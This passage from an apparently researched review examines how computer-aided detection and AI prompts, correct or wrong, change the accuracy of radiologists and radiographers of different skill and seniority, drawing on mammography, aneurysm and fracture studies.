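The gain of 0.016 in sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028) comes from 1,977 decisions, so it amounts to about 32 more correct ones, or less than one per reader. The loss of 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257) comes from far fewer decisions. Without prompts, the six skilled readers were right in 36 of their 89 decisions about hard cancers. A fall of 0.145 means about 13 fewer correct decisions, leaving about 23, or roughly two extra missed cancers per reader. The confidence interval corresponds to a total of three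 to 23 fewer correct decisions.

### How a missing mark could mislead a good reader

The program correctly marked only four of the 15 hard cancers. On the other 11, readers saw either no mark or marks in the wrong place. The paper's tables disagree about how many cancers the program marked correctly overall, with 41 in one and 45 in another, but even if the four extra were all hard cancers, it would have marked only eight of the 15.

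The usual explanation for the loss is that good readers dropped correct suspicions when the program left an area unmarked. A skilled reader notices a faint distortion and leans towards recalling the patient, but decides against it because the program has not marked the distortion. A weaker reader who never noticed the distortion has no suspicion to drop. The skilled reader would be relying on the absence of a mark, though in an unusual way, because they have already examined the area.

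Readers sometimes treated the absence of a mark from the program as a reason not to recall a patient. Researchers saw this during about a month of observation, reported in a 2005 paper by Alberdi and colleagues. They also heard a reader say of a marked area that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". The manufacturer's instructions warned readers not to decide on the basis of a missing mark alone. But most films had marks, so an unmarked film was more informative than a marked one, and it was reasonable for readers to give the absence of marks some weight.

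A handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, *Computer Aided Detection*, suggests another way the same error could happen. A reader who knows that prompts are coming may give a doubtful film a provisional "no recall", expecting the program to catch any mistake. If the program marks nothing, the reader keeps that decision. The reader has not changed any judgment because of the program, but would have recalled the woman without it.

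The strongest experimental support comes from *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), a study originally designed to measure how often readers err when the program does. The researchers assembled films from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and chose them so that the program had failed on 20 of the cancers. Twenty readers from the original trial judged the films with prompts and found 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the films were simply hard, the researchers then gave them to 19 other readers without prompts, who found 68%.

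Experienced readers who knew where to look thought six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. The results below are for the other 24.

| What the program did | Found with prompts | Found without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked nothing | 33% | 54% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 55% | 67% |
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| All 24 cancers | 61% | 73% |

The readers with prompts did worst on cases where the program gave no prompts, as the explanation predicts. They seem not to have realised how poor the program had become. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as in the original trial, when it had missed about twice that share. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

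But the two groups may not have been equally skilled. The researchers decided to add the second group only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers without prompts also scored nine percentage points higher on the cancers that the program had marked, where prompts ought to help. If that gap reflects a difference between the groups, the prompts lowered readers' scores by about 12 points on the unmarked cancers and only about three on the miscued ones. The readers without prompts also recalled more healthy women (14% against 10%), so they may have been more willing to recall anyone.

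The 2004 study did not sort its readers by skill either. It suggests that a program's failures can mislead experienced readers, but not that they mislead the best readers most. The same is true of a study by Taplin and colleagues that the handbook chapter describes. In that study, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without a similar program and overlooked more of the visible cancers that it had not marked. The chapter's evidence that harm grows with skill comes from a different field. In a 2005 experiment, a spelling and grammar checker's omissions did more damage to people with better verbal skills.

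### Six readers and the role of luck

One reason for caution about the 2013 analysis is that Povyakalo and colleagues placed the dividing lines where the map showed gains turning into losses, then tested the groups on the same decisions that had produced the map. An interval calculated this way is too narrow because it doesn't account for the other places the lines could have gone. They describe the analysis as exploratory. They also found a loss for the six skilled readers on the 20 cancers that screening had originally missed (−0.12, with an interval of −0.22 to −0.01), but many of these were probably the same hard cancers.

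Regression to the mean is a more serious problem. A reader's score on any one occasion depends on both skill and luck. The top scorers have usually had better luck than most, so their next scores tend to be lower even if nothing else has changed. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the six best readers by their results without prompts, then used the same results as the baseline for measuring the prompts' effect. Some of the six would have done worse on the other reading even without prompts.

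Without prompts, all 50 readers together were right in 229 of 748 decisions about hard cancers, or 31%. If the six scored 40% only because of luck, they should have fallen back to about 31% on the other reading, or 27 correct decisions in 89. They made about 23. Regression to the mean could therefore account for nine of the 13 lost decisions, and a shortfall of the remaining four could easily occur by chance. The six probably did have some real advantage on hard cancers, in which case regression explains less of the drop, but six readers with 15 hard cancers each are too small a sample to tell how much less.

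Luck also affects the difficulty scores, but in the opposite direction. A cancer that seemed hard partly by chance should seem easier at the other reading, which would hide a loss. The effect is small because 50 readers contributed to each score.

Povyakalo and colleagues reply that the skill score was not significantly correlated with sensitivity (p = 0.08). They seem to reason that if readers earned high scores mainly by recalling few healthy women, choosing the top scorers does not pick out people who were lucky with cancers. But with 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is closer to weak evidence of a link than to evidence of no link. On the hard cancers, where the loss appeared, the six were ahead of the others by 11 percentage points (p ≈ 0.03 in a simple test on the published counts), so regression would be expected to lower their results there.

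This objection applies much less to the small gain among the other 44 readers. They make up nearly the whole sample, so their average was already close to the overall average. Without prompts, they found 89.8% of the easier cancers, compared with 90.1% for all 50 readers. Complete regression to the mean would have raised their sensitivity by 0.003, but it rose by 0.016.

The results for those 44 readers also raise a difficulty for the usual explanation of the loss. The handbook chapter argues that wrong prompts could do less sensitive readers little harm, because they were very unlikely to recognise the difficult cancers anyway. But they found 29% of the hard cancers without prompts, which gave 193 correct decisions that a missing prompt might have overturned. The whole trial produced about 17 more correct decisions with prompts than without. Taking away the gain of 32 and the loss of 13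 leaves a net loss of about two for everyone else. Even if the six skilled readers had found every easy cancer with prompts, the other 44 could have lost only about 23 of their 193 correct decisions on hard ones, or 12%. The six lost 36%. If missing prompts make readers abandon correct suspicions, it is not obvious why the effect should be three times as large for the best readers, whereas luck alone would produce that pattern.

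A fairer test would score skill on readings outside the comparison, or equally on the readings with and without prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, took the second approach with data from the same trial. They averaged both reader skill and case difficulty over the two conditions to avoid regression to the mean. The most skilled 10–20% of readers still missed more with prompts. This is better evidence of a loss than the reply in the 2013 paper, although it comes from the same readers and another exploratory model.

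### Losses on cancers that the program had marked

The 2008 analysis supports the finding that the best readers did worse with prompts, but it undermines the explanation that missing marks led them to dismiss cancers. It covered only cancerous areas that the program had marked correctly, and the best readers still did worse on those of moderate difficulty. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may simply distract skilled readers. Alternatively, readers who have dismissed hundreds of false marks may come to treat a mark on a doubtful area as a reason to be less suspicious, which would be algorithm aversion.

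The 2013 paper has a similar gap. When Povyakalo and colleagues checked the correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers separately, they found no significant effect on the skilled readers in either group. Small numbers are a weak explanation, because they counted 15 incorrectly prompted cancers, which gives six readers about 90 decisions, as many as they made about the hard cancers. If wrong prompts caused the loss, it should have been at least as clear in those 90 decisions. The largest loss in their models is on correctly prompted cancers, where the estimated chance of a recall falls from 71% to 28%, but that estimate is for the skill level of the single best reader.

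The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reported on a 2008 conference talk by Alberdi. According to the report, readers who were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks, as the checking view would predict. This finding may also be compatible with skilled readers doing worse on unmarked cancers, since someone can be good at dismissing false marks and still be too reassured when the printout shows none.

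Some decisions counted as correct may also have been luck, because the 2013 analysis credited a reader with finding a cancer whenever he or she recalled the woman. For the 2008 paper, the researchers checked the readers' paper forms to see which areas they had marked. Among the 45 cancers that remained after the most obvious ones were left out, about one correct recall in seven was for something other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without, so they do not bias the average. But they must make up a larger share of the few recalls that hard cancers received, and they may include some of the skilled readers' 36 correct decisions.

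In the analysis of marked areas, the average reader was two percentage points more likely to judge a cancerous area suspicious when the program had marked it correctly, and almost four points less likely when it had not. Both effects were statistically significant. Wrong prompts therefore harmed readers' performance on average, but it remains uncertain whether the most skilled readers were especially vulnerable to them.

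### Whether people and machines find the same cancers hard

The evidence on the program's own performance is more reliable, since it does not depend on six readers. The program's value of r was 0.82 on the easier cancers and 0.27 on the hard ones. In the 2005 paper, readers without prompts missed 14% of the cancers that the program marked correctly and 57% of those that it did not, so the program was least useful where readers most needed help.

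Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because small or faint tumours are harder for both readers and the program to detect. But the program had marked the cancer in 314 of the 741 misses that readers made without prompts. If readers had acted on all of those marks and lost nothing elsewhere, they would have missed about 14% of cancers instead of 25%. With the marks in front of them, they still missed 279 correctly marked cancers, presumably because the correct marks looked much like the wrong ones. Alberdi and colleagues propose tuning such programs to be more sensitive to the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss. That might help readers more than a better overall score would, if the extra detections were cancers they had not already found.

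Current AI could help more with cancers that people miss. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on cases from the Australian screening programme, in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently. A panel reviewed the earlier mammograms of 729 women with cancer and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to a recall. The models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of those that screening had caught. The gap was about seven percentage points for each model, while R2 ImageChecker had a gap of 55 points between easier and hard cancers.

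The two gaps are not strictly comparable. R2's hard cancers were ones that at least half of a large group of readers had missed under test conditions. Two busy radiologists may overlook a cancer that most of their colleagues would have seen, so some of the Australian cancers may not have been hard. Jiang and colleagues also compared the outlines that two specialists drew around each tumour and found that both models were less sensitive when the specialists disagreed about its position.

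However, people and AI miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. The researchers chose these cases because of the disagreement, so the study can't be used to estimate how often people and AI disagree. It does show that people miss some large tumours that AI detects, and even a very good reader could benefit from AI in those cases.

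### Experiments with modern AI

An AI that fails less often can still mislead readers when it fails. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues showed mammograms from 60 women to ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged them without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. Fourteen of the women had cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

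This is a much larger loss than in the British trial, but the AI's failure to mark cancers may not have caused all of it. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the study can't separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed over the six weeks. Readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, with the median share falling from 79% to 61%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women, whose images had three false marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and only two did with it. Readers deferring to the AI would have recalled more of these women. A general reluctance to recall in the second round would explain the fall among healthy women and part of the fall in cancers found.

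Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This fits the attention view, that people search less when the AI marks nothing, but the change is small beside a 32-point loss in sensitivity. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had long experience with mammograms but little with AI. This inexperience may have made them slow to recognise its failures.

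A Swedish study provides more direct evidence that AI can lead readers to dismiss a correct suspicion. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. As in Swedish practice, two of them read each case and discussed any that either had flagged. They worked first without AI and then with it, again six weeks apart. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed before.

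The radiologists had also rated how suspicious they found each case, which shows where the AI changed their minds. After seeing the AI's assessment, radiologists in one of the two reading positions dropped 30% of their tentative suspicions, and those in the other dropped 48%. Both groups dropped at most 10% of their stronger suspicions. Most of the dropped suspicions were wrong, but 57 were correct. An AI that fails to flag a cancer therefore does most harm when the reader is already unsure, and skilled readers are likely to be unsure about hard cancers. The study cannot show whether skill protects them, because the paper is inconsistent about which position had the more experienced radiologist.

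In studies that compared radiologists of different grades on ordinary mixtures of cases, the senior ones did not lose accuracy on average with computer help. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents from 57% to 62% and that of senior residents from 55% to 64%. Consultants went from 68.5% to 70.5%, but the true change could be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about six. This fits the idea that experts have less to gain, but grade measures seniority, and the consultants' average could include a loss on the hardest cancers. None of these experiments ranked readers by their unaided accuracy and cancers by their difficulty, as Povyakalo and colleagues did. A proper repeat of their study would need a separate unaided test to rank the readers, and many more than six readers in the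 top group.

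## Wrong AI suggestions shown to radiologists of different seniority

The analysis of the British mammogram trial ranked readers by measured skill, but most researchers sort them by years in the job or by certification. In four experiments that sorted readers this way and showed them wrong AI output, junior readers were more likely to follow it. The results for senior readers are less consistent. False marks on brain scans did not sway them, but wrong ratings of mammograms seemed to mislead them badly.

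### A sham AI and a missing baseline

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard system for classifying breast images. Its main categories run from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (very likely cancer). The category guides what happens next, so a woman in category 3 usually has a follow-up scan and one in category 4 a biopsy.

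The readers saw a category next to each mammogram that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The category was right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table adds details of the readers' experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

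| | Least experienced (11 readers) | Middle group (11) | Most experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The fall from about 80% to 20% in the least experienced group combines what readers gained from right suggestions with what they lost to wrong ones (G + L in the net-effect formula), plus any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms behind the figures. The loss from wrong suggestions cannot be isolated because nobody rated either set without AI, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged.

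A later study gives a rough idea of how much of the fall in accuracy might reflect help from right suggestions and how much might reflect harm from wrong ones. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten residents (doctors training in radiology) rate 223 breasts without AI. The residents had 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging, and they chose the same category as two experts 47% of the time. If the least experienced readers in the 2023 experiment would also have scored 47% alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 33 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 27. This is only an illustration, because the studies used different images and different standards for a correct answer.

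The lack of a baseline also weakens the comparison between junior and senior readers. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers scored 26 points higher than the least experienced, but they would presumably have scored higher without AI too. If their unaided lead was also 26 points, wrong suggestions lowered both groups' scores by the same amount, and if it was larger, wrong suggestions lowered the senior readers' scores more.

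The most experienced readers rejected the AI's suggested category on 18% of the mammograms where it was right and at least 45% of those where it was wrong. (The second figure is a minimum because a reader can reject one wrong category and choose another.) For the least experienced readers, the figures were 20% and at least 20%. The most experienced readers could evidently tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but there is little sign that the least experienced could. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high. The average score was 4.0 for the least experienced group, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

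The beginners had some reason to defer to the AI. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own ratings two out of ten. The AI's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, so a reader who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Weighting the percentages in the table by the number of right and wrong suggestions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the least experienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the most experienced. By this measure, the two less experienced groups would have done better to follow the AI more, and the most experienced group was only slightly more accurate than the AI.

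Dratsch and colleagues worry that once radiologists trust an AI, they may "stop critically engaging with the AI results", according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, reports that readers spent less time on each mammogram as the experiment went on. They may have been checking less, or just getting used to the software.

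In a review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because each reader saw both right and wrong suggestions. The design does support the existence of an effect, since differences in difficulty could hardly explain a fall from 80% to 20%, but it doesn't establish the size of the loss. Sánchez also notes that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than that of AI systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences.

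### Brain scans read with and without AI

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, measured how well readers performed without AI. Nine readers searched 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Three were residents with at most a year in neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists with four to 14 years in the specialty.

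The AI was a commercial product, and its mistakes were real. On ten of the scans it had marked at least one harmless structure, most often a loop in a blood vessel. On the other ten it had marked only real aneurysms. Each reader judged every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's marks and once without. Each session included some scans with marks and some without, so a general shift in the readers' caution between sessions would not look like an effect of the AI, as it could have in the eye-tracking study of British mammogram readers.

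Before the first session, the researchers showed the readers five correct detections to build their trust. They also told the readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Readers then rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and recommended any follow-up.

| | Residents | Radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless structures rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
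| The same structures, with false marks from the AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended for them, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended for them, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Real aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Real aneurysms found, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally sure that the structures were harmless. An existing difference in skill therefore can't explain the gap that appeared with AI, though it could explain the gap in the mammogram experiment.

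Groups of three readers can support only a modest conclusion. Each reader contributed ten of their group's 30 ratings, so those ratings are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. The residents' shift towards suspicion was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the test compared ratings rather than readers, so the result is stronger evidence about these three residents than about residents in general. A comparison of three readers with three others can never reach the usual significance threshold, because even if every resident had shifted more than every neuroradiologist, chance would produce a complete split, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

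The lack of a significant change in the other two groups is also weak evidence that the false marks had no effect on them. The middle group's drop from 18 to 14 may be real, and there may have been a small effect on the neuroradiologists even though their total stayed at 19. However, the net change of 12 ratings among the three residents must involve at least two of them, since each rated only ten structures. The study shows that some specialists can dismiss a false mark and that some beginners cannot, even when they would have been confident without the mark.

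The residents also gained most from the AI, finding all the aneurysms with it and only 69% without. Whether this is worth the extra false suspicions depends on how rare aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one, and that an AI detects 91.2% of these patients and correctly clears 83.5% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag about 18 with an aneurysm and 162 without, so about one flag in ten would be right. (The paper says one in nine, which seems to come from dividing the true flags by the false ones.) If residents reacted as they did in the experiment, the AI would lead them to find about six more aneurysms and order about 65 more follow-up scans for healthy people.

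The neuroradiologists had almost no room to find more aneurysms, which is consistent with the little-to-gain view, but their average reading time fell from 154 seconds to 118. Reading faster might have a downside that the experiment could not detect, because it did not test how readers respond when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software for high sensitivity, and they worried little about what it might miss.

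Senior readers might also follow false marks more often in a hospital than they did in this study. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

### Students and qualified radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested many more people with a much less accurate AI. The 94 participants were 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. Thirty-three of the radiographers had at least six years' experience. All the participants looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI had performed well on laboratory test images, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study.

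Each participant received three examinations at random, each with two or more images. For every image, participants first judged whether anything was wrong, then judged again after seeing a heatmap. This coloured overlay showed which areas had most influenced the AI. At the end of each examination, they saw the AI's yes-or-no verdict with its percentage confidence and gave a final answer.

| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
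|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI was right, before and after its output | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, before and after its output | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| Said the heatmap changed their mind | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| Said the verdict changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Trust in the AI (0 to 5), at the start and end | 4.1 → 3.4 | 3.9 → 3.2 |

Wrong output lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points for students and 4.3 for qualified radiographers. Right output raised it by 13.0 and 14.7 points. The break-even value of r is therefore about 0.42 for students and 0.23 for radiographers, so in this experiment the more senior group could benefit from a less accurate AI than the students could. This is the reverse of the invented example of the novice and the expert. The radiographers had a lot of room to improve because they were right only 57%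 of the time without AI. Poor viewing conditions probably contributed to their low accuracy, since 43% of the participants used a mobile phone and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation.

The difference between the two losses is uncertain. Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy across examinations, giving each examination equal weight regardless of how many people had judged it. Pooling all the decisions instead gives losses of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers. The final scores after wrong verdicts come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. By a simple calculation, the difference between the losses has a standard error of about 12 points, more than twice the reported difference.

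The before and after scores also measure slightly different things, because people gave their first answers about single images and their final answers about whole examinations. A fracture that is invisible from one angle may be obvious from another, so seeing every image probably improved the final answers regardless of what the AI suggested. If so, the table overstates the gains and understates the losses in both groups.

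Participants' reports of changing their minds are better evidence that students deferred more, because the differences were statistically significant for both the heatmap (p = 0.023) and the verdict (p = 0.044). Radiographers changed their minds less often but gained at least as much when the AI was right, which suggests that they were better at judging when to change. However, people are not always aware of what has influenced them, so these self-reports may be inaccurate.

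Trust fell by 0.7 points in both groups after only three examinations, although nobody told the participants the correct answers. Presumably they noticed AI verdicts that contradicted what they saw in the image, or heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of it. Their doubts did not fully protect them, since their accuracy still fell where the AI was wrong.

### When senior readers resist wrong advice

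False marks did not sway the neuroradiologists, yet wrong categories seemed to mislead experienced mammogram readers badly. Part of the explanation is that nobody knows how much accuracy the mammogram readers lost. The scoring may also have made their errors look worse than they were. Cîrlig and colleagues found that their residents' unaided ratings matched the experts' exactly in 47% of cases but came within one category in 89%. Readers who hesitate between categories 3 and 4 and follow the AI's suggestion are scored as completely wrong if it is wrong, even though they saw all the relevant findings. The error is still serious for the patient, who may have an unnecessary biopsy or go without one she needs.

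The kind of advice probably mattered too. A neuroradiologist can often look at a marked spot on an artery and see that the supposed aneurysm is a loop. There is no such definite way to see that a category 4 should be a 3. Sánchez proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when clinicians can easily check its output by inspecting a flagged area, and misleads most when checking takes as much thought as reaching the answer alone. The sham AI in the mammogram experiment complicates this a little because it displayed a heatmap as well as a category, though a heatmap doesn't settle how suspicious the finding is.

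AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment that comes closer to testing the idea. Researchers manipulated the AI's output and counted how often readers made an error by following it. The least experienced readers did so in 41.7% of the manipulated cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. When the AI also showed a heatmap to explain its output, the rates fell to 20.0% and about one in six. Making the advice easier to check helped the junior readers more and nearly closed the gap between the groups.

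Heatmaps do not always have this effect. In the radiography study, they lowered accuracy on abnormal examinations from 66% to 58%, and the AI's verdict then raised it to 72%. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the overlays may have been too coarse to be useful. Readers who can't interpret an explanation have another reason to doubt their own judgment.

Trust built up beforehand could also have played a part. The mammogram readers first worked through ten cases in which the AI was always right, while the brain-scan readers saw five examples of its successes. Ten agreements with one's own judgment may well be more persuasive than five examples chosen by someone else. But the radiographers began with nearly as much trust as the students after no build-up, and none of the three experiments varied the amount of build-up, so the size of its effect is unknown.

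Reliance also depends on whether readers commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's output. The brain-scan readers had to look at the marks first. Most of the ratings that rose with AI were for arteries that the same readers had confidently called normal in the session without it, so the marks created new doubts. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, residents first rated every breast on their own, and four weeks later saw the AI's output together with their earlier answers. They changed only 9.7% of their categories. The rate was 27.0% where they had rated their confidence at two out of five, and 3.6% where they had rated it at five. Of the changes, 61% moved towards the experts' rating and 37% away from it. The AI in this study was not deliberately wrong, so the low rate of change is not comparable with the rates in the sham experiment, but it suggests that juniors might hold on to correct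 judgments more often if they had to record them first.

Low confidence may explain much of the juniors' deference. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Residents may therefore defer to software much as they defer to senior colleagues. In a 2026 study of ten readers who received advice from a language model, Song and colleagues concluded that expertise "may serve as a safeguard against persuasive but incorrect rationales", according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

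Experiments that score only how readers interpret an image can miss effects on how they manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which residents received wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. The accuracy of their BI-RADS categories did not fall significantly, but the accuracy of their management decisions did. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. The simulation had no senior group, so it is unclear whether experienced radiologists would have done the same. The remarks about legal risk in the aneurysm study suggest that some would have.

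In all four experiments that compared grades of seniority, senior readers appeared to make fewer commission errors. Each experiment has serious weaknesses, but these differ enough that they are unlikely to explain the shared pattern. In a much larger study of 140 radiologists, however, years of experience did not predict who benefited from AI. The four experiments' result also applies only to wrong advice that readers can inspect, not to omission errors. On cancers that the AI missed, the experienced British readers in the eye-tracking study did much worse with the AI than without it. An experienced analyst may similarly be good at rejecting false detections, such as boxes around water troughs, but still overlook a truck that the AI failed to mark.

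## Whether years of experience predict who benefits among 140 radiologists

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists and found that none of years of experience, specialty or past use of AI tools reliably predicted who benefited. A hospital therefore may not be able to predict from a radiologist's career how much an AI will help, even if senior readers reject more wrong advice. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's overall gain or loss, the net effect in the formula, whereas the seniority experiments mostly looked at responses to wrong advice.

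### Estimating one radiologist's gain

The radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from a pool of 324 patients at Stanford. For each patient, they estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. For half of their readings, they also saw probabilities from CheXpert, an academic AI model from 2019, for the same findings. The 107 radiologists who worked for teleradiology companies read X-rays from 30 patients with the AI and from 30 different patients without it. The other 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and read X-rays from the same 60 patients with and without it, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

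The standard was the average probability given by five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience. A radiologist's error was the distance between their own probability and that average. If the specialists averaged 80 and a radiologist said 60 alone and 70 with the AI, the error fell from 20 to 10, a gain of 10 points.

One person's measured gain is partly luck, especially if the person read different patients with and without the AI. Yu and colleagues therefore used a method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each measured gain towards the group average:

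estimated gain = (s² × group average + v² × measured gain) ÷ (s² + v²)

Here s is the standard error of that radiologist's measured gain, and v is the spread of true gains across radiologists. If s and v are equal, the estimate falls halfway between the radiologist's own result and the average. A noisier result moves the estimate closer to the average.

Radiologists' estimated gains from the AI still ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points, averaged over all findings. For comparison, their unaided errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The average gain was close to zero, but the AI helped some radiologists and harmed others.

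### Years, specialty and use of AI tools

To estimate how well a perfect predictor could separate the radiologists, Yu and colleagues split the 136 who had answered a survey by their estimated gains. The upper half gained 0.47 points and the lower half lost 0.36, a difference of 0.83. They then tried to predict the gains from three facts: whether a radiologist had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. They fitted a model to half the radiologists and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and the rest gained 0.09. None of the three facts predicted the gains on its own either.

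Each of those two averages has a margin of error of about 0.32 points, so the true difference could be as large as roughly 0.45 in either direction, about half of what perfect sorting produced. The study could therefore have missed a moderate relationship between experience and benefit, but experience can't be the main reason why some radiologists gained and others lost. Splitting the radiologists at six years also puts someone with seven years' experience in the same group as someone with thirty. All the participants were professional radiologists, whereas the mammogram and brain-scan experiments included near-beginners.

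### Whether weaker readers gained more

Task skill might predict who benefits even if years of experience do not. Yu and colleagues also tested unaided error as a predictor. To avoid the regression to the mean that makes the British mammogram result hard to interpret, they compared a radiologist's gain on each patient with the same radiologist's average unaided error on all the other patients. They also repeated the analysis without this precaution to see how much it mattered.

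| Unaided error | Gain, same patients used for both measures | Gain, separate patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (best readers) | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| Fourth | +0.98 | +0.30 |
| Highest (weakest readers) | +0.41 | −0.42 |

When the same patients were used to measure both skill and gain, the best readers appeared to lose more than a point and weaker readers appeared to gain (p < 0.001). With separate patients, only the middle group clearly gained. The best readers' loss was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the overall relationship between skill and gain was not significant.

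Noise in the skill measure also makes any relationship with skill look weaker than it is, and using separate patients does not fix this. Yu and colleagues corrected for it by dividing the slope by the share of the variation in measured skill that was real. In the analysis without separate patients, the correction raised the slope from 0.309 to 0.357, which implies that about 87% of the variation was real. The noise was therefore modest, and correcting for it did not make the relationship significant in the analysis with separate patients.

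Good readers also remained better than weak ones when both had the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a 2026 meta-analysis, likewise found that junior clinicians were less accurate than senior ones even with AI, after allowing for the type of scan.

A reanalysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), suggests that skill matters more than the 2024 result implied. Martin used all 227 radiologists from the larger experiment that had supplied Yu and colleagues' data, scored each judgment as right or wrong, and kept skill and gain separate in a similar way. Martin also measured calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time but 93% confident on average has a gap of three points.

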